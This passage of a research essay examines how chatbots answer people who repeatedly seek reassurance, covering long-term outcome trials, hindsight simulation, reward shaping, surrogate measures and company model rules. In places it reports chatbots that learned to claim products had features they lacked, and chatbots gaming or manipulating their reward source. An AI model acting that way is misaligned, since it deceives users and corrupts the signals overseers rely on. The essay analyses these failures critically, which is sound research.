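Anderson and colleagues want these follow-ups to be opt-in, and want developers to use them first for evaluation, and for training only after validating them. People who opt in will differ from those who don't; they may have more time or like the chatbot more. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who warned that short experiments over-represent very active users and miss anyone who doesn't use the product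 during the test. The first bias is partly welcome, because very active users are the people most at risk from repeated reassurance, but the data will also leave out people who have given up on the chatbot in despair.

Dropout is a more serious problem. Luettgau's team reached about 95 percent of its participants two to three weeks after a single conversation, while the 28-day trial of ChatGPT lost more than 60 percent. If people drop out at random, the result only becomes less precise. But if two versions of a chatbot are equally good, symptom scores follow a bell curve, and the worst-off fifth of one group stops answering, those who remain will look 0.35 standard deviations better on average than the other group, though nobody has improved. So, as in the missing trial, the developer would have to keep following people who stop using the chatbot.

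How much a company must know about each person depends on how it uses their questionnaire answers. It can compare two versions of a chatbot using only each person's score and a record of which version they had, without reading any conversations. To train on individual replies, it must connect the score to the text of the chats, which in Ruth's case include her fears in her own words.

### Finding the replies that mattered

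By the time Ruth fills in a questionnaire, she may have received hundreds of replies, and it is hard to tell which of them affected her answers. This problem, called credit assignment, is already hard within one conversation. In a common training method, the model has several conversations from the same starting point, and each gets a final reward. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward, divides by the group's spread, and applies the result to everything the model wrote in that conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that useful questions, mistakes and later repairs in a conversation therefore all get the same credit. If every conversation in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

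With enough conversations, the differences average out, because bad replies appear more often in conversations that end badly. But nobody can rerun Ruth's three weeks from the same evening, the way a computer can run the same conversation eight times.

Searching existing records for replies that tend to precede bad outcomes would be easier, but it can make harmless replies look harmful. Ruth asks more when she is more anxious, so many reassuring replies will precede her worst weeks even if they do no harm. Similarly, a chatbot that saves its most careful replies for the users who seem most distressed will appear to make people worse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, that let researchers check such methods against the true effect. Estimates from ordinary records were often biased, even with elaborate statistical corrections, and some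 were in the wrong direction.

Random assignment removes this problem, but the developer still has to choose whether to randomise each reply separately or assign each person a policy, a rule for replying that stays the same throughout. Suppose that 100 reassuring replies leave people 0.3 standard deviations worse off than 100 supportive ones, and that each reply contributes equally. If the developer randomised each reply, nearly everyone would get about 50 of each kind. With so little difference between users, detecting the effect would take about 35,000 people. If the developer randomised policies instead, about 350 people would be enough.

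A developer who randomises policies learns less about single replies. This matters little for reassurance, because the suspected harm comes from repetition, and the policy determines how often the chatbot repeats it.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Some researchers avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a team from Princeton trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The shopping version works like this:

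1. A simulated customer has a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops. The chatbots know the features of three products, and the customer doesn't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. Knowing this, the customer says which shop gave better service.
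5. The developers use these choices for ordinary preference training.

Without the third step, this would be preference training with AI-generated ratings. The team tried giving the customer either partial hindsight, which is limited information such as whether the chosen product meets the requirement, or oracle hindsight, which is the full set of information.

The first two rows of the table come from simulated customers and a small Llama-2 model. The other rows come from 200 people who used a Llama-3 model. Benefit is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a product that has the feature, benefit is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

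| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers' rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers' benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret about the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a company that looked only at those ratings would not have noticed that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. Hindsight still helped when the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small model it was training. Simulated benefit was then 0.12, only slightly lower than with the large model.

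Liang and colleagues attribute the result to what the chatbot can influence. A customer who rates the chat as it ends is predicting how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction too hopeful. The world model can determine what the television does without reading the chatbot's sales pitch. Even when the world model is wrong, trying to mislead it would not raise the chatbot's rating.

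That argument does not apply to anxiety. The conversation has no effect on a television's resolution, but in Ruth's case it is the suspected cause of the outcome, so the simulator needs it as input. A chatbot could then learn to write things that make the simulator predict recovery. Simulating anxiety would also require knowing how reassurance changes distress over several weeks, which nobody has measured. A language model would probably base its predictions on textbook accounts of OCD, so training on those predictions would build the textbook theory into the chatbot without testing it.

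The choice of what to reveal also affects the evaluator's judgment. Suppose the simulator shows an evaluator that Ruth's mole was still harmless three weeks later. The reassuring reply now looks even better, because it turned out to be right. To judge its effect on her anxiety, the evaluator would need to see how her nights went after that reply and how they would have gone after the other one. Partial hindsight caused a similar problem in the shop. One chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks as the only suitable model and left out a $770 one that also had them. The customer learned nothing about the other products, so had no reason to complain.

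The hindsight would also have to cover a long period. Liang and colleagues prove that after *N* steps of hindsight, the part of the comparison an evaluator can't see is at most *d*^(*N*+1)/(1 − *d*) times the range of one step's reward, where *d* is the discount factor. If each step is a night and *d* is 0.9, the bound with no hindsight is nine times the range of a single night's reward. It takes 43 nights of hindsight to bring the bound below a tenth of that range. People in the shopping study typically finished in about five minutes, including the time to see the outcome.

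Simulators for emotional support exist, but they cover one conversation. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play a user and update two numbers after each reply, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the chatbot. A reply is rewarded for lowering the first or raising the second. Training on these rewards raised a small model's score on the team's own test from −22.4 to 22.4. The credit assignment works, but Reply A in the toy model, which cuts distress by four points, would receive four times as much reward for emotion as Reply B. In some scenarios, the chatbot has to keep a boundary under pressure from the user, and it can succeed without fully satisfying them. A developer could write similar scenarios in which Ruth goes to bed without another answer.

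### Three signals at different prices

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that developers could build without a complete simulation of the user's life. The easiest to produce is a score for a single reply, based on features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping the user leave an ambiguity unresolved, inviting another perspective, and separating emotional support from agreement. A language model could score millions of replies this way overnight. It would be harder to show that these features lead to better outcomes. Like the penalty in the toy model, a marker that rewards uncertainty would also have to avoid penalizing the plain first answer about the mole.

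A value model takes more work, because the developer has to collect conversations from people whose later outcomes are known and train a model to predict the outcome from the conversation so far. If the prediction for Ruth worsens after a reply, that reply gets a lower score. The developer can score every reply this way without waiting for the outcome, but the model learns from correlations. Its prediction may worsen because Ruth has just mentioned that she hasn't slept for a week, and the reply that prompted her to say so may have been a good one. Data from users randomly assigned to different chatbot policies would help separate a reply's effect on the outcome from problems the user already had.

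The most expensive option is to compare whole trajectories and prefer those that end with less regret or greater clarity. This avoids having to decide which reply was responsible for the outcome. But each label requires following a person for weeks, and the person who did better may have been less ill at the start. A fair comparison needs people who started out similarly anxious, or large groups assigned at random.

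Anderson and colleagues would use these signals alongside separate targets for truthfulness, support and the user's independence, with firm limits on failures such as manipulation. A chatbot trained only to reduce Ruth's questions, for example, might stop telling her to see a doctor about bleeding.

### Rewarding progress along the way

Even after a developer has chosen a long-term goal, a model learns slowly from a reward that arrives after 12 weeks. The usual remedy is to add small rewards for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. Careless shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

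If training rewarded a chatbot each time a user's distress fell but didn't penalize it when the distress rose again, the chatbot would have the same incentive, because it would earn the most reward from users whose fear kept coming back.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ, which is higher the closer the state seems to the goal. Each step then earns an extra reward:

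F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Moving towards the goal adds reward and moving away subtracts it, so going in a circle gains nothing. In the toy model, the potential could be the negative of the user's distress. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for the first night and for the return of the worry are as follows.

| | Reply A (reassures) | Reply B (supports) |
|---|---|---|
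| Distress before and after the reply | 6, then 2 | 6, then 5 |
| Extra reward for the reply | +4 | +1 |
| Distress when the worry returns | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Extra reward for the return | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the data end when Ruth closes the chat, the developer sees only the first reward and prefers A. Shaping therefore requires someone to measure her distress when the worry returns, possibly in another app or at her doctor's.

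Shaping also doesn't change the goal. Over a whole sequence without discounting, the extra rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. The last potential must be zero, so the total is the same whatever the chatbot says, and the half-points in the table cancel out. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards therefore never change which behaviour is best under the original reward. If the original reward is a thumbs-up, the best policy is still the one that collects the most thumbs-ups. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for one family of learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with a good first guess about the value of each state. Shaping speeds up learning but adds no evidence about what is good for the user.

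A good potential estimates how things will turn out, so a value model could supply one. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to train chatbots for emotional support. The system tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs for empathy met, and credits each reply for reducing that distance and for the progress that follows. The score of the largest model trained this way rose from 68.9 to 84.2 on a test of such conversations. But reducing the distance is also the final goal, so a chat counts as a complete success if the user feels fully understood at the end, regardless of what happens afterwards.

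### Early measurements as stand-ins

A company that doesn't want to wait 12 weeks for each result can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. It uses past data to build a formula that predicts the 12-week symptom score from first-week data. Then it runs a one-week experiment, applies the formula to everyone in it, and compares the average predictions for the two versions of the chatbot.

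This gives the right answer only if the early measurements capture every route by which the change affects the later outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) sets out this strong assumption in a study of 200 experiments at Netflix. If a version of the chatbot leads Ruth to start questioning her sister again, and the first-week data come only from the chatbot, the formula won't account for that effect.

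Online platforms have used surrogates for years, mostly with success. In 95 percent of the Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. The experts at the workshop agreed that effects seldom reverse direction over time, and that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome, is often hard to beat.

They also agreed that content quality is one area where reversals happen. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual filters against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube did the opposite and demoted videos it classed as trashy or like tabloids. Watch time was 0.5 percent lower than the comparison group's after three weeks, but higher after three months. A surrogate based on the first few weeks would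 have given the wrong long-term prediction for both changes.

Repeated reassurance resembles clickbait in that people like it at once and may be worse off later. In the toy model, a user who worries once a week would show this reversal. However, the outcomes on these platforms were activity and watch time, so the precedents show that a company can misjudge its own business by relying on an early signal, but not that any platform has predicted its users' health.

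The choice of early signals also reflects the goal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest recommender that is rewarded for deeper sessions and return visits, and that treats a look of under a second as a bad sign. Those signals are reasonable for someone choosing a sofa, but they would reward a chatbot for Ruth's problem, which is long sessions followed by return visits.

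Surrogates can also stop working once a company acts on them. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and sends everybody a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before. If a company rewarded its chatbot for a longer gap before a user's next question about the same fear, the chatbot might learn to discourage questions altogether.

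To estimate a surrogate from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the formula has measurements. A formula that uses sleep, distress and repeated questions would need at least three, and nobody is known to have run even one on reassurance. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a less demanding approach, which treats early measurements as imperfect evidence of the later outcome instead of replacements for it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is still no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

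### How many people it would take

The size of such an experiment depends on the smallest difference that the developer wants to detect. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, not the discount factor above. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d (its power). If people also fill in the questionnaire at the start, the developer can adjust for how anxious they already were. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment removes 49 percent (0.7 squared) of the variation and reduces the number of people needed by the same percentage.

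| Difference to detect | People per group | With starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 standard deviations | 4,360 | 2,220 |
| 0.19 | 435 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 90 |

The smallest difference is the one Kirk's team found between emotional and political conversations, and 0.19 is the average effect of mental health chatbots on anxiety. The sample sizes count only people who finish the study. If a study lost participants at the same rate as Luettgau's trial, it would have to recruit about 2,340 people per group for 2,220 to finish. At the dropout rate of the 28-day ChatGPT trial, it would have to recruit about 5,750 per group, and the larger sample would not remove the bias from dropout.

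Testing on all users would hide the effect. If repeated reassurance leaves 5 percent of users 0.3 standard deviations worse off and does nothing to the rest, the average difference is 0.015 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 70,000 people per group. A study would need far fewer people if it recruited only those who already bring the same worry back several times a week. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effect in people with OCD and the effect in people with health anxiety takes about 1,400 people in total, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size.

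### Noise, intrusion and gaming

A later outcome contains less information about any one reply than a thumbs-up does, and critics of long-term measurement say this makes it too noisy to train on. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) likewise treats long-term rewards as slower to observe and noisier than clicks or likes. But noise shrinks as more people are measured, and the figures above show that comparing policies takes a manageable number of people. More data would not fix the problem with thumbs-ups, which is that they measure only Ruth's relief.

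The objection about privacy is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups could encourage intrusive data collection or surveillance, and ask for signals that are opt-in, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They add that companies already train on engagement and retention, which may also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify a new intrusion, and a symptom score attached to a name is more sensitive than a heart reaction to a message. A company could reduce the risk by letting an outside research group hold the questionnaires and report only group averages. These would be enough to compare policies, but not to train on individual conversations. A weekly question about moles could also prompt Ruth to start checking again, so the wording and frequency would need testing too.

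A chatbot might also learn to change what people report without changing how they are doing. Williams and colleagues argue that a system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward in any way it can. Their simulated chatbots did so within one or two exchanges. If the reward depended on a questionnaire, a chatbot could tell users they are making wonderful progress, persuade them that checking every night is just being careful, or drive away users likely to give bad scores. Han and colleagues also found that training on hearts created ways to game the reward.

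The delay offers some protection, since a chatbot can hardly learn to game a score that arrives 12 weeks later and reflects hundreds of replies. Value models and per-reply markers remove that protection because they give the chatbot an immediate score, and it can learn which phrases raise it. Developers could keep some measures out of training, such as ratings by clinicians who never see the chats, and check whether these improve along with users' own reports. If self-reported anxiety falls but the clinicians see no change, the chatbot has probably learned to improve users' reports without reducing their anxiety.

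### What companies could do now

Using later outcomes to evaluate a chatbot is feasible today. Two groups of 175 people who often seek reassurance would be enough to detect a moderate difference, and academic teams have already followed far larger groups for three or four weeks. Companies also have the means to run such studies. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or longer. Companies would mainly need to add questionnaires, consent and clinicians to write the rules for recognising a repeated question.

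Choosing between models this way is possible but awkward. A 12-week trial with a follow-up three months later takes about half a year, and by then the company may have replaced both models. Testing policies, such as answering once or answering every time, makes more sense because a company can carry the better policy over to its next model. It could then use short conversations with simulated users to check whether each new version still follows the policy. For general releases, a company could also give a small group of volunteers a symptom questionnaire and hold back a version that does clearly worse, though a few hundred volunteers would be too few to detect small harms.

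Training directly on symptom scores is not realistic yet, because a trial with 350 people produces only 350 final scores, while Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million records. Developers could instead use the trial to find which features of a reply are associated with better outcomes under random assignment, then train on those features. One candidate is expressing confidence that the user can cope when they ask again with no new information. Developers would have to repeat the trial after training, because the chatbot might learn to express this confidence to everyone, including someone whose mole has started to bleed.

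## Who decides when comfort should be withheld

Suppose researchers ran the missing trial and found that people whose chatbot answered each worry once ended up 0.3 standard deviations less anxious than people whose chatbot answered every time. That would show which policy works better on average, but not whether a company may use it on Ruth when she wants her answer again. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the group answered once would be less anxious than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 58 percent of the time.

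Even with a perfect forecast of how each reply would affect Ruth, someone would still have to choose between how she feels tonight and how she feels next month. In the toy model, the reassuring reply is better for anyone with a discount factor below 0.75. They may be short-sighted, or they may badly need sleep before a job interview in the morning.

### Ruth at midnight and Ruth the next day

People caught in a cycle of reassurance often want conflicting things. One Reddit user in Barkhuff's study wrote, "How do I stop using AI for reassurance? I cannot take it anymore!!" A chatbot that declined to reassure this person would serve a goal they already had. *Can I Trust My Body?* describes a similar conflict in its lead researcher, who asked ChatGPT to tell him he was safe when he panicked, but between episodes brought it his symptoms and readings as problems to work out.

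In a test scenario from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a teacher found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago and has booked a doctor's appointment. She asks for reassurance and no problem-solving, although she knows that reassurance helps "for maybe twelve minutes". GPT-4.1 agreed to be her "borrowed voice" and spoke of repeating kind, true things. It scored 9.0 for restraint in giving advice, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5. That measure suits someone who has asked for no advice, but it doesn't show whether the comfort was good for her.

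Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers a way to choose between such wishes. It treats reliance as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". The Reddit user who wants to stop clearly would not endorse it. Ruth's case is less clear, because she thinks she has a medical question and might want the fifth answer just as much when she is calm. If so, only somebody else's judgement counts against giving it to her.

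Clinicians, the obvious candidates to decide, also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that experts rating replies about mental health agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. If desirable and undesirable replies were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Clinicians who write general rules for a chatbot also don't know Ruth, even though they know the disorder.

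### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Ruth is an adult with a question about her own body, and the chatbot has a true answer. If the company withholds it because she has asked before, it has decided that it knows better than she does how much she should hear. She did not ask for treatment. A therapist who uses exposure and response prevention explains it beforehand, and the patient agrees to it and can leave. The parents in the SPACE trial were acting for their own children, with a therapist's help. Nobody at the company has seen Ruth's mole, and the company has neither her agreement nor a parent's authority.

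The company also has its own interests. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. A company facing such claims has reasons to make its chatbot more guarded, and it can present the change more respectably as concern for users' well-being. Anthropic says it does not want Claude to give "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", and wants it to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them".

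Scale makes the problem worse. A sister who refuses to answer Ruth affects only Ruth, who can argue back. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, and one change to its training could affect how it answers all of them. Some of them would be ill, and a chatbot that has classed them as anxious may treat a real symptom as one more worry.

Anderson and colleagues accept that pushback can become coercive even when a company calls it coaching, and that training for well-being means choosing between contested ideas of what is good for people. They also cite research in which people resisted heavy-handed guidance.

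No chatbot is neutral, which weakens the charge of paternalism. A company that trains its chatbot to answer every time also makes a choice for Ruth without her agreement, based partly on ratings from people who wanted relief. The policy in the missing trial also withholds very little, because Ruth's first answer stays on her screen. If the chatbot points her back to it, the company has hidden nothing from her. Paternalism is a strong objection to refusing a first answer or secretly restricting replies, but a much weaker one to declining to repeat an answer.

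### Consent, reasons and the right to override

Anderson and colleagues propose optional modes in which a chatbot that pushes back should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user should be able to overrule it or leave the mode. Companies should also disclose what each mode is optimised for. Anderson and colleagues concede that this does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit those choices.

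The case for letting Ruth override the mode is weakest when she most needs the mode. At midnight, she can use the override to ask again just by writing "just tell me". Suppose she told the chatbot at three in the afternoon not to repeat its answers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, an instruction in a later message replaces a conflicting earlier one of the same rank, so her midnight instruction would replace the afternoon one.

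A company could instead let Ruth decide, while she is calm, how long an override should take to come into effect. She could choose five minutes, as in Karr's exercise for clients, or the next morning. Ruth would still make the final decision, but the urge would have time to fade. The delay could not apply to new symptoms. Ruth could also get around it by opening a different chatbot in ten seconds, and nobody appears to have tested such a delay.

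Most people who need an opt-in mode may not know they need it, since Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75 percent of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed. Suppose only people with a diagnosis would consider the mode, half of them switch it on, and half of those override it on a bad night. The mode would then help one in sixteen people with OCD. A plain label might reach more people, because somebody who would ignore an "OCD mode" might recognise themselves in "for when I keep asking the same thing".

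The objection to deciding for users is weaker when they are children. Other people already make many decisions for a 13-year-old, though those people are usually parents rather than chatbot developers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs.

For adults, the alternative to opting in is to change the default slightly, so that the chatbot responds to a pattern in a user's questions unless the user objects. This requires a way to identify which users' questions form a pattern.

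### Whom a detector would flag

A hypothetical program reads one message and judges whether the writer has OCD. It is right 90 percent of the time, both for people with the disorder and for people without it. If 2.3 percent of users have OCD, the results for 10,000 users would be:

| | With OCD | Without OCD |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 230 | 9,770 |
| Flagged | 207 | 977 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 8,793 |

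The software flags 1,184 people, of whom 207, or about 17 percent, have OCD. People without OCD outnumber those with it by more than 40 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The true share would probably be lower, because the 2.3 percent counts everyone who has OCD at some point in their lives. If only half of them have it now, about 9 percent of flags would be correct. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in detecting rare crises, where it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Among 900 million users, the imaginary software would wrongly flag about 88 million.

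Whether 17 percent is good enough depends on what the chatbot does after flagging someone. There are nearly five false alarms for every correct flag, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if it helps a person with OCD about five times as much as it harms a person without it. A gentle remark might meet that standard, but withholding medical information probably would not.

Repeated asking is better evidence. Suppose that 40 percent of people with OCD, but 1 percent of others, ask about the same fear five times in a week without adding anything new. A rule that flags this pattern would flag 92 people with OCD and 98 without, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. It would miss 138 of the 230 people with OCD, but wrongly flag a tenth as many people as the first detector. Both percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones.

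Counting anxious-sounding messages would work less well. A person who writes anxiously once will probably do so every time, so the fifth such message adds little information, and "Is this mole cancer?" looks much the same whoever writes it. Repetition is the behaviour suspected of doing the harm, so a chatbot can respond to it without deciding whether Ruth has a disorder. Some of the 98 people without OCD may have health anxiety and might benefit from the same response.

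Zaboski and colleagues likewise propose counting how many times a patient returns to the same worry. Their draft assessment for clinicians records how long people use AI but doesn't count that time toward the severity scores, because they think purpose matters more than amount. A rule based on hours would flag the person using AI to learn Spanish. They have not yet established how well the assessment measures what it should.

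A chatbot needs memory to count Ruth's repeated questions across separate chats, but it can also miss repeats within a single long conversation. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may drop older messages when a conversation grows too long to process, so it could lose its earliest answers to the users who ask most often.

### What a false alarm costs

People repeat medical questions for good reasons. They may not have understood the answer, or a doctor may have told them to take their blood pressure every day and watch for a change. The teacher is anxious about a real lump. If she writes on the fifth evening that it feels bigger, and the chatbot replies that she can cope with uncertainty, she may wait for an appointment she ought to bring forward.

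The distinction can be hard to make with panic. *Can I Trust My Body?* explains that the chest pain, racing heart and breathlessness of a panic attack can feel like a heart attack, and that clinicians first rule out immediate physical danger. A chatbot can't do that from a description. A history of false alarms makes panic a more likely explanation the next time, but the person could still have heart disease.

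The chatbot should therefore assess any new symptom afresh, even if anxiety seems a likely cause. Some people would learn to mention a small change each night to get another answer. That does some harm, but less than overlooking an illness. When a message is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what has changed, though asking every night would prompt Ruth to check the mirror again.

### What the companies have written down

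OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that bear on Ruth's fifth request.

| Company | Rule | What it implies for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoid "unrealistic reassurances" when discussing mental health | No guarantees, but a true answer is allowed |
| OpenAI | Never "change or quit the conversation" on that subject | The chatbot may not end the chat or change the subject |
| OpenAI | Prefer a confident right answer to a hedged one or none | The chatbot should repeat its answer |
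| OpenAI | Briefly note a conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect their decision | The chatbot may point out the pattern, but Ruth can insist |
| Anthropic | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is, whom people do not visit out of compulsion | Her nightly returns are a warning sign |
| Anthropic | Serve long-term well-being without being overly paternalistic | The chatbot must judge how far to push |

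OpenAI also forbids white lies. If a user who has cheated asks whether his girlfriend will forgive him, the model may not say that she surely will, because that would be lying to reduce his anxiety. But in an example headed "User asks for reassurance", someone asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" That is the right answer for nearly everyone, but a person with scrupulosity, a form of OCD involving fears of being immoral or sacrilegious, could keep coming back to ask for it again. None of these rules covers repeating a true answer that the user has already received several times.

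The rules also differ in who can override them. OpenAI prefers defaults that users can change, partly to avoid being paternalistic, and its rule on mental health is one of these. But users can't override its rule on real-world ties, which bars ChatGPT from engaging in a relationship that undermines their capacity or desire for human company. OpenAI therefore already limits what adults may choose in one case, for a harm that also builds up slowly. It could treat reassurance the same way, but it would need better evidence than anyone has now.

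OpenAI promised in August 2025 that ChatGPT would help users weigh personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of deciding for them. This is easier than Ruth's case because the question of whether to break up has no correct answer for the chatbot to withhold.

Written rules are also only aims. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow them.

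### Acting before the outcome data arrive

A company can act without tracking users for weeks, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT that October. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, trained the model to follow them and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. The table gives the figures for the three areas OpenAI worked on.

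| | Emotional reliance | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in everyday use | About 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 42% | 39% | 52% |
| Desired replies on an automated test, before and after | 50% and 97% | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% |

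Among 900 million users, the 0.15 percent would be about 1.35 million people a week. The improvement was probably real, since clinicians and automated tests both found it, but its size is less certain. On the automated test for emotional reliance, undesired replies fell from 50 to 3 percent, a drop of 94 percent, while clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results needn't match, but the automated test also measured how well the model followed guides that OpenAI had trained it on.

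Ruth would probably not appear in any of the three columns. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance covers people who seem exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Ruth has no particular feelings about the chatbot and only wants information. A company could write a similar guide for repeated reassurance, with examples of the first, fifth and thirtieth request. Such a guide would need tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which OpenAI said in February 2026 it was developing.

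Clinicians also judge a reply immediately, but unlike users they feel no relief from it, and they know why the fortieth answer might differ from the first. But if the theory of reassurance is wrong, or holds for OCD but not for health anxiety, clinicians will pass the mistake on to the model. Rules based on their judgement should therefore be easy to change when trial results are published.

There is less agreement on what a chatbot should do once it notices repetition. Barkhuff suggests that it might stop answering repeated questions, pause conversations that have lasted for hours, or respond differently to common types of OCD. Zaboski and colleagues warn that an environment that never provides answers is not ideal either, and that deciding how much to withhold takes clinical judgement. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* calls for chatbots to respond to its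 simulated OCD user by "gently limiting reassurance" and encouraging tolerance of uncertainty.

Anderson and colleagues propose a graded response that begins with a nudge, moves on to a challenge and suggests outside help when more is at stake. The chatbot might answer Ruth's first question fully and clear up any misunderstanding at the second. At the third, it could mention that she has asked before and ask whether another answer would help. It would stop repeating the answer only after that, and if the questions continued for weeks, it could suggest talking to a doctor about the worry itself. Each step is a little worse for a wrongly flagged user than the last, and the chatbot takes it only when the evidence is stronger.

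A fixed rule, such as refusing every fifth request, would be easier to test than judgement. Anthropic objects that a model trained to follow a rigid rule even when it fails the user may learn that it "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". But judgement can be inconsistent. *Can I Trust My Body?* cites a study in which major chatbots consistently refused the most dangerous questions about suicide and answered the safest, but were inconsistent with those in between. Requests for reassurance nearly always fall in this middle range. The paper proposes that chatbots provide "Closure", a stopping point for repeated checking, but does not test how to produce one.

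### Two replies to a fifth request

It is one in the morning. Ruth has asked about the mole four times since half past eleven, and now she writes that nothing has changed, that she is sorry to keep asking, and that she just needs to hear once more that it isn't cancer. A flat refusal might read:

> I have already answered this question four times. I can't give you any more reassurance, because reassurance makes anxiety worse. Please contact a mental health professional.

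This stops the repetition, gives a reason and contains nothing new for Ruth to analyse. It is also hard to argue with, which helps when someone is determined to get an answer. But it states as fact something that researchers have not shown for people like Ruth, and it treats her as a psychiatric patient because of one bad night. It doesn't help her through the next ten minutes or invite her to come back if the mole changes. Going without reassurance may also frighten her more, as it did the patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed. One person in Barkhuff's study had turned to AI because they felt they needed reassurance "or I might hurt myself", and a chatbot that shuts the conversation down would give such a person no chance to say so.

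A supportive reply might read:

> It sounds as if the doubt has come back, and that's hard at this hour. You've said nothing has changed, so I have nothing to add to what I told you earlier. I could repeat it, but the relief seems to fade sooner each time. I think you can feel unsure tonight and still go to bed. If you notice something new, we can look at it properly. Would you like help winding down?

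Like the statements that parents practise in SPACE, this reply acknowledges Ruth's fear and expresses confidence that she can bear it. It describes what has happened tonight without naming a disorder, explains why the chatbot is not repeating itself, and allows for the possibility that a symptom is real. It also tells her where to find the answer, so she loses no information.

Ruth may still take "I don't have anything to add" as mild reassurance. The offer to look at anything new could prompt her to inspect her arm again, but leaving it out would be riskier. If she asks a sixth time, repeating the same words could make them part of the ritual, so the chatbot should give a shorter reply and keep helping her wind down.

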